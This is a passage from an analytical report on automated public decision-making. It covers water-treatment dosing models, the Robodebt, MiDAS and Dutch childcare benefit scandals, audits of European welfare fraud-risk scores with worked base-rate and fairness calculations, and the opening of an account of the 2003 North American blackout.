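It is also hard to separate cause from effect in the records. Operators add more coagulant when the river is dirty, so a naive model could link high doses with cloudy water and wrongly predict that coagulant makes it worse. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of prediction at a working drinking-water plant, points out that weather can spoil a controller's predictions even after it has correctly learned that more chemical reduces turbidity. As with bail decisions, the records never show what would have happened under a different choice, here how the same water would have responded.

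This limits retrospective claims about savings. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a deep-learning study that estimated how cutting the predicted dose by 5 to 20 per cent would affect turbidity. Such estimates can help plants choose what to try first, but they are least reliable for the largest cuts if operators rarely dosed that low.

Rare floods barely affect a model's overall score. A model that fails for 20 hours a year is right 99.8 per cent of the time, yet those may be the hours when the river carries the most dirt and microbes. Cleaning the data can make these hours even harder to see. In *Development of Drug Input Analysis and Prediction Model* (Seong, Kim and colleagues), K-water researchers removed outliers and turned one-minute readings into hourly averages before modelling the doses at one plant. Removing outliers is sensible when they are sensor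 faults, but averaging can hide a real spike. If turbidity jumps from 20 to 200 NTU for six minutes, the hourly average is only 38.

Drift in a plant can come from the river, the equipment or the sensors. Retraining takes little computing time: the wastewater simulator needs only six and a half minutes for two years of data. It helps when the river has changed and the sensors are sound, but when a sensor has drifted, retraining can cause dosing errors later. If a turbidity sensor gradually comes to read 50 per cent too high, and engineers retrain the model on those readings while operators keep the doses right, the model learns to match the inflated readings with the correct doses. When somebody then cleans the sensor, the readings fall to their true level and the model sets the coagulant dose too low.

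Haining's staff cleaned and calibrated their sensors about once a week. Before a plant lets a model control the dosing pump, it should run the model passively through at least one storm season and check the model's doses on the day after staff clean the sensors.

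## Benefit decisions: evidence from courts and inquiries

When the dosing model at Haining failed during storms, operators dosed the water by hand. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan automated decisions about who owed money back and removed most of their staff from the process. When the software made mistakes, claimants usually had to find and prove the errors themselves.

Nobody tested these systems against a parallel line, as Haining did. Most of what we know about them comes from courts and official inquiries, which can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and so can reveal more about why officials acted as they did than a street trial or plant study can. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Even so, according to the summary of its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, direct evidence was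 so scarce that the commissioner relied heavily on emails and briefs.

Inquiries look only at the worst cases. In Tweede Kamer's *Toespraak Voorzitter* (2024), the speaker of the Dutch lower house called a parliamentary inquiry the chamber's heaviest instrument and said it did not use one lightly. Inquiries do not count the systems that caused no scandal, so three disasters could mean a failure rate of 30 per cent among 10 systems or 0.3 per cent among 1,000. The cases below are therefore good evidence of how automated benefit decisions fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

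### Robodebt: an average used as proof

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The main source is the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview chapter.

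Software compared the income people had declared to the Department of Human Services with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The department had matched these records for years. Before Robodebt, it picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. Robodebt took on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year.

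It asked people to explain the discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then calculated a debt from the result.

This goes wrong when income varies. Suppose a cleaner earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no income. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight:

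(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = 1,000.

To keep the numbers simple, say that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. The cleaner was entitled to $600 in each fortnight without work, and that is what she received. On an income of $1,000 she would have been entitled to only $200, so the software finds an overpayment of $400 a fortnight:

13 × (600 − 200) = $5,200.

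A 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, could raise the demand to $5,720, even though she declared her income correctly every time and owes nothing.

Logging on might not have helped her, because if the website showed $26,000 and she truthfully confirmed it as her income for the year, the software could still average it over the whole year and raise the debt. Exact dates would have prevented the error, since averaging over only the half-year she worked gives $2,000 a fortnight and no debt. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year.

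Averaging also conflicted with the Social Security Act, which based benefits on actual income in each fortnight so that people got help when they needed it.

An agency that claims a debt would normally have to prove it, but Robodebt made people prove they did not owe the money. Some needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online.

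In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By 27 January 2017 it had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase.

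### Why Robodebt continued

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Legalising averaging would have meant changing people's entitlements retrospectively, which parliament might well have refused to do.

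By December 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. News reports described false debts and a young man's suicide. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals began to set debts aside because an average alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but did not appeal or change its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem had little chance of learning about them.

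Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who had ignored a chance to provide better information. This has some merit, since people should not be able to keep an overpayment by ignoring letters. But many letters went to old addresses or unused online accounts, and a failure to reply is not evidence of what someone earned. The 2017 legal advice supporting this defence cited no legislation or case law.

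The defence still persuaded the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. Officials at first gave the Ombudsman only the favourable advice, and handed over the 2014 warning when pressed. His April 2017 report did not question the scheme's legality and found that its debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report against their critics. In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

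Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced the government to stop raising debts on averages alone. It did so in November, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and cancelled another $1.751 billion. These sums overstate the false debt, because the government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, and some of those people did owe money.

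A class action brought further compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the 2022 payments under the first settlement at about $112 million. According to the agency's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), some claimants appealed after further evidence led them to believe that this settlement was unfair. The new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, provides another $475 million in compensation and could total $548.5 million with legal and administrative costs. People who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the online system's full launch.

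### MiDAS: silence treated as fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt by deciding that people had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Somebody who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost the job would appear to earn $400 a week throughout the quarter, so a truthful report of no income in week five would look false.

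The system then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account without explaining the suspicion. One question asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information. If the person admitted it or failed to reply within ten days, the system automatically made a finding of fraud. The person had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of four times that amount. For a $3,000 benefit, the total would be $15,000 before interest.

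Many people no longer used their accounts. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes one of them, Teddy Broe. He missed the agency's messages, and the agency took his tax refunds. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway. About three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits. It eventually repaid both men.

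The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from the state's first review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for a larger group, made up of people who had not appealed.

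| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If all the cases in the first review belonged to the computer-only group, the reversal rate among the rest of that group was about 74 per cent. Applying 93 per cent to every case would therefore overstate the error rate. Cases with an investigator had a lower rate, but this may be because the computer sent investigators stronger cases, not because they prevented mistakes. An experiment would make it easier to test whether human review helps.

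The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency argued that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received too much benefit but had not intended to commit fraud. At an earlier stage of the review, its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed only 5 per cent of reversals to the absence of an overpayment. So a 93 per cent error rate for fraud does not mean that 93 per cent of people owed nothing. But this is a weak defence of MiDAS, whose task was to identify fraud. A person who received $3,000 too much by honest mistake owed $3,000, and a finding of fraud added $12,000 to that debt.

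A contractor warned in May 2014 that the original documents for older cases were often no longer available. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but that figure alone should have prompted a wider check. Claimants alleged that officials took judges who raised concerns off fraud cases. They also alleged that the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. If so, the agency had a financial reason not to search thoroughly for errors.

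An earlier lawsuit ended with Michigan suspending collection, and the state banned findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies identified by computer. Michigan Public (2017) reports that the state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of workers who could sue at about 40,000. Dissenting justices argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy.

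Two agency supervisors won in the federal case a year later. Chief Judge Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, wrote that the four remaining claimants had several procedural protections before they could lose benefits and had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The lower court had refused to let them represent a wider group, so the ruling did not decide whether the state had treated other people lawfully.

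### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form wrongly or paid too little of their own share, and withdrew their allowance without telling them why. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that thousands of families had to repay the money, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a late document. They could not appeal or apply for debt relief.

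The tax authority also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score new ones, and staff checked those with high scores. In a 2024 debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024), a member of parliament said the authority had used nationality and dual nationality as risk indicators without a legal basis. The speaker added that parents had faced an excessive burden of proof while the authority lost documents they had sent in.

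Parliament investigated twice. For *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives questioned witnesses under oath. It found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021. The second inquiry looked at why the affair had happened. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), it found that stricter fraud laws had led agencies to punish innocent mistakes, while budget cuts and digitisation left people with less help in completing forms.

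The Council of State, whose judges hear final appeals in such cases, told the second inquiry that it had long been unaware of the financial ruin. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the Council said in its defence that the tax authority had always promised payment arrangements. That may explain why judges underestimated the hardship, but not why a late document should count as fraud.

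In February 2024 many parents were still waiting for compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The inquiry's first witnesses, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, or System Risk Indication, was a separate Dutch system that linked records from bodies such as the tax authority, benefit agencies and municipalities to pick out people for fraud investigations. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) gives the government's description of the scoring. Each risk indicator carried points, and less probable indicators carried more. A total below a fixed threshold did not lead to a flag. One indicator was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering multiple vehicles in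 a short time.

Rarity alone is a poor sign of fraud. Suppose 1 in 100 honest households has several garages, and so does 1 in 100 fraudulent ones. Garages are then rare but useless as an indicator. What matters is the ratio

P(indicator | fraud) / P(indicator | no fraud),

which is 1 in this example. If 5 in 100 fraudulent households had several garages, the ratio would be 5, and finding them would multiply the odds of fraud by five. The government said that it had verified its indicators in practice. It refused to disclose them or the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not check.

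The government also argued that SyRI compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree" and did not learn. The court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning (large neural networks) at the time, although the law left room for it. It also agreed that combating fraud was a pressing need. But it ruled that the legislation breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. A report marking somebody as a fraud risk could stay on file for two years without that person knowing.

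The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and those with an immigration background but had no data to measure it. The court reviewed the legislation and did not investigate individual flags, so the judgment gives no error rate.

### How much of the harm came from machine learning

| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
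|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or unlawful rule | Average income proves a debt | No reply means fraud | Minor errors count as fraud |
| Reversed burden of proof | Payslips up to five years old | Ten days to answer an unexplained suspicion | Excessive proof demanded from parents |
| Fewer staff | Officers removed from most cases | No human backup for 22 months | Less help with forms |
| Learned model | None | None in the finding of fraud | Chose applications to check |

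Robodebt and MiDAS both caused harm without needing machine learning. The Australian commission described Robodebt as a rigid system of "business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. MiDAS used logic trees, which are branching rules written by programmers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A separate contractor agreed to supply fraud-analysis software to work with MiDAS, but the written rules produced the automatic finding when a questionnaire went unanswered.

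The averaging rule did the most harm when the department used it as proof. Under the old procedure, the cleaner's $26,000 might have prompted a check, but one call to her employer would have cleared her. Under Robodebt, the department dropped that call to save money. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could have found the cleaner's false debt with simple arithmetic. The commission recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts can examine them.

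Bringing staff back into decisions doesn't fix a bad rule if they still have to apply it. Michigan brought staff into the process after August 2015, but claimants alleged that the staff used no more discretion than the software. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers, but it continued to average incomes.

In the Dutch affair, the learned model affected who came under suspicion. If the tax authority had chosen applications at random, nationality would not have affected the selection, but a family with a late document would still have faced a ruinous demand. If it had kept the model and asked only for the missing document, some families would have faced unfair extra checks but kept their savings. Machine learning can therefore account for part of the discrimination, but laws and officials made the punishment severe.

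## Fraud-risk scores: evidence from audits

The Hague court could not measure bias in SyRI because the government would not disclose the system's risk model. Journalists have since obtained the code, data or results of several other scores that European agencies use to decide whose benefits to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, did most of the audits covered here. It looks for systems that may do harm, so its cases, like those of a public inquiry, cannot be used to estimate how common bias is. But it publishes its methods in unusual detail.

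### When fraud is rare

Suppose 200 of 10,000 benefit recipients are committing fraud. A model catches 80 per cent of them, or 160, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,800, or 980. Of the 1,140 people it flags, only 14 per cent are committing fraud.

The model is still much better than chance, because 1,140 people picked at random would include only about 23 fraudsters. The agency can truthfully claim that its model finds seven times as many fraudsters as random selection would, even though six out of seven people it flags are innocent.

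Changing the threshold to miss less fraud means wrongly flagging more people, and vice versa. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use plausible figures for a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Fraudsters caught | Fraudsters missed | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 | 196 | 34% |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
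| Low | 190 | 10 | 2,940 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle wrongly flags 13 more people for each extra fraudster caught, and lowering it from middle to low wrongly flags 65 more for each extra fraudster.

The base rate depends on what the agency counts. In Amsterdam, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates put fraud at about 3 per cent of applications. Rotterdam found a breach of the rules in 21 per cent of a random sample, but a breach can be an honest mistake. In France, only 7 per cent of checks prompted by the national score end in a finding of fraud, so scores promoted as fraud detectors seem to find mostly mistakes.

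### How auditors test a score

An auditor who has the working model can change one input at a time. To test whether gender affects the scores, the auditor makes two copies of everyone's records, lists everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scores both. Any difference in scores must come from the gender input, because nothing else changed. This test cannot detect a proxy, meaning an input that stands in for another. A model with no gender input would pass even if it penalised something far more common among women.

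An auditor can use the results of past investigations to compare error rates between groups, such as the shares of honest women and honest men whom the model flags. But those results mostly cover people with high scores.

If investigators also check a random sample, the auditor can estimate how often each group makes mistakes and compare that with how often the model flags the group. None of the outside audits below had all three of the working model, the results for each group and a random sample.

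### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the last version of the model for an audit published in 2023, as they explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it in a file whose source code contained the actual records, without names.

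The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data and produced a number. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the software combined the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

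Braun and colleagues compared real groups in the data and also ran the one-input test, counting the top tenth of scores as high-risk. The two methods can give very different results. Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of 1.7, but when only the input for having one child changed, the factor was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that tend to go with being a parent. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, and changing only the gender input widened the gap to almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics had partly offset the effect of that input.

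Language mattered more. When the auditors listed everyone as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they listed everyone as speaking good Dutch. It flagged more than five times as many when they listed everyone as a migrant mother as when they listed everyone as a single Dutch man.

Age was the most important input, and younger people scored higher. Only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, although this age group made up nearly 7 per cent of the city's recipients. Even a simple percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

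The training cases were also far from a random sample. About half involved a breach, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample, and many came from anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups. If tips uncover more fraud than other methods, and people report women more often, a model will learn to link women with fraud even if women commit no more fraud than men.

The auditors did not know which people in the training data had broken the rules. They could show that the model treated groups differently, but not whether this matched real differences in behaviour.

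The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of checks that find a breach, checks guided by the model would find about 32 breaches per 100 instead of 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh for a gain of 11 breaches per 100 checks, though the gain is small for such an intrusive system.

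Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It now considers the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. WIRED, which worked on the investigation, reports that outside auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

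### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam meant its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications go to investigators, and to avoid the faults of earlier systems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Developers could see how each input affected a score.

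Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

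The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in that data between non-Western applicants and errors. In tests on earlier applications, the gap almost disappeared. When the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

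| Who or what did the flagging | Nationality: who was wrongly flagged more | Gender: who was wrongly flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A low threshold would explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction.

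Chance may partly explain the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of them. A gap of 22 per cent would then mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, and a difference of 18 people could easily arise by chance. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on consultants.

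### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam's first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, it flagged 43.9 per cent of the non-Dutch and 25.9 per cent of the Dutch. But 39.6 per cent of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

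This can happen because the base rates differed. The published percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation in the eyes of the city's staff. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of real cases that the model catches and d the share of its flags that are wrong. The model correctly flags a share tp of the group, and for every correct flag there are d/(1 − d) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the honest share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

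f = t × p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d).

If a model catches the same share of real cases in two groups, and the same share of its flags are wrong in each, it must wrongly flag a larger share of honest people in the group where fraud is more common. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 100 real cases in A and 200 in B. The model catches 80 per cent of the cases in each group, and half of its flags are wrong in each. In A it wrongly flags 80 of 900 honest people, or 9 per cent. In B it wrongly flags 160 of 800, or 20 per cent. The agency could raise the threshold for B until honest people in both groups faced the same risk of being flagged, but it would then miss more of the real cases in B.

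Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that a gain on one measure must always bring a loss on another, because a more accurate model could reduce wrong flags in both groups and narrow several gaps at once. But when base rates differ, a model cannot make t, d and f all equal between groups unless it catches nobody or never flags anyone wrongly.

An agency that wants to avoid wasted investigations will probably look at the share of flagged claimants who did nothing wrong, while an honest claimant has more reason to care about the share of honest claimants who are flagged. Amsterdam chose its measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But reweighting by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

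### Sweden

The Swedish audit could test whether base rates explained the gaps because its data included a random sample. The model scored parents who claimed an allowance for staying at home with a sick child. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, refused to release the data, but its supervisory body provided them. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 selected at random.

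In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. Yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select a woman, and among parents who had made no mistake, it was 1.7 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. Its flags were also slightly less reliable for women. Because women and men made mistakes at roughly equal rates, the agency cannot defend these disparities by citing the mathematical conflict between fairness measures that arises when those rates differ. This is probably the clearest evidence of unfair treatment in any of these audits.

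The result for people with a foreign background is more open to dispute. The model's critics can point out that, among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to get a flag as those with a Swedish background. The agency can respond that flags on people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often as flags on people with a Swedish background.

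Försäkringskassan later designed its own fairness test, which compares a group's share of the model's selections with its share of a random sample. The group passes if the first share is more than half and less than double the second, and the two differ by no more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so they would still pass if they made up just over 22 per cent of the model's selections. The model would then be selecting about three and a half times as many women as men.

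The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that selection for investigation is no disadvantage, because a human makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. It stopped using this model in the summer of 2025, after the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) had opened an inquiry. IMY closed the case that November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

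Försäkringskassan said it had withdrawn the model to assess its compliance with the EU's new AI law, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. The withdrawal covers only that model, and in a 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, the agency says it uses data-driven methods for various kinds of checks.

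### France and the United Kingdom

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households every month. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* tested the scoring model used from 2014 to 2020. People who worked while receiving disability benefit averaged 0.66, above the 0.6 at which most investigations began, while families with a stable income averaged 0.33. Some cut-offs made little sense. For example, the score rose if a household had last emailed the agency three or four months earlier, but fell again at five months. CNAF's director confirmed in 2023 that the agency had never audited its models for bias.

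CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the developers excluded gender, address, nationality and records of contact with the agency, and that disability benefits are no longer an input. The training data came from 12,000 randomly chosen files, which avoids one of the main faults of Rotterdam's system. The model looks for overpayments that total at least €600 and last six months or more. Of the random files, 18 per cent had one.

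Low-paid work still raises the score. One input is the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages. In one of the model's two parts, receiving more than €250 a month of it multiplies the estimated odds of a large overpayment by 2.7. This would raise a household's estimated chance from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent.

CNAF replies that claimants must declare their income every quarter for this benefit, so mistakes are common. In the random files, 42 per cent of households receiving more than €250 a month had a large overpayment, against 11 per cent of those receiving none. These figures are good evidence that the input predicts overpayments, but they don't show whether the state should check low-paid workers more often. CNAF also points out that random selection would mean more checks on households with no income. It plans to compare the model's results with those from random selection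 and from checking the households that receive the most money. This should show how much the score adds.

The agency has published the code but not the training data, according to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that 25 organisations are asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm. The national rights ombudsman has supported them. It found in its opinion on the case that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established", according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

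In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions assessed its model for vetting Universal Credit payments in February 2024. Computer Weekly reports that the assessment found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Statistically significant disparities can be small. With 100,000 people in each group, for example, referral rates of 2.0 and 2.2 per cent would differ significantly. Outsiders need the actual rates to judge the harm. In July 2025, civil rights groups criticised the department for a "worrying lack of transparency" about its use of AI.

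### Would caseworkers do better?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, the work went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision" in the story carried by the Pulitzer Center. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

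This criticism of the city is fair, but it does little to support using the model. In the pilot, Smart Check found problems no more reliably than the caseworkers did, and it sent more people to investigators. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also argued that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. That objection also applies to caseworkers, whose bias can be just as hard to detect.

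Agencies can also prevent some mistakes, which leaves fewer to find. Absence data from employers may do this in Sweden, and since March 2025 France has used payroll records to fill in much of the income declaration for two major benefits. CNAF expects far fewer overpayments as a result. But Robodebt used employers' data too, so such data helps only if it covers the right period and claimants can correct it.

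### What happens after a flag

Most of these audits count flags, but a flag can lead to very different kinds of checks. About a third of the checks that CNAF's score prompted in 2024 took place in person, often at home, and the rest were document checks. The score prompted less than 1 per cent of all the agency's checks but 46 per cent of those done in person. Two groups with equal flag rates could therefore be treated unequally if investigators visit one and write to the other.

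An agency could easily test Sweden's claim that selection is no disadvantage by following people after they are flagged. It could record how late their payments were, how many lost money they were entitled to and how many gave up their claims. In Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, but they may still delay payments that people need for rent. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), the French ombudsman (Défenseur des droits) says that automation's effects on the people targeted are inadequately evaluated.

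Audits of fraud scores also overlook people who receive too little. A quarter of the money that CNAF's checks corrected in 2024 was owed to claimants, but its score targets only overpayments. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. CNAF already uses its data to reach people who may be missing out on the *prime d'activité*. Someone contacted by mistake in that search would probably spend a few minutes reading a letter.

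## Outages and intrusions: evidence from investigations

After a large power cut or a day of grounded flights, governments usually order an investigation that reconstructs events minute by minute. Benefit agencies, by contrast, seldom find out what happened to the people their scores flagged. Most of the failures in this section involve ordinary automation, such as alarm programs, message queues and hand-written rules, and neither of the two big outages below involved a learned model.

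### The 2003 blackout

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy.

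Two programs that should have warned people failed that afternoon. One was FirstEnergy's alarm software, which alerts operators when a line goes out of service or a measurement passes its limit. The other was a state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's network.

A state estimator works out the condition of a whole network from readings that are incomplete and slightly wrong. It usually looks for the voltages x that minimise

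Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²,

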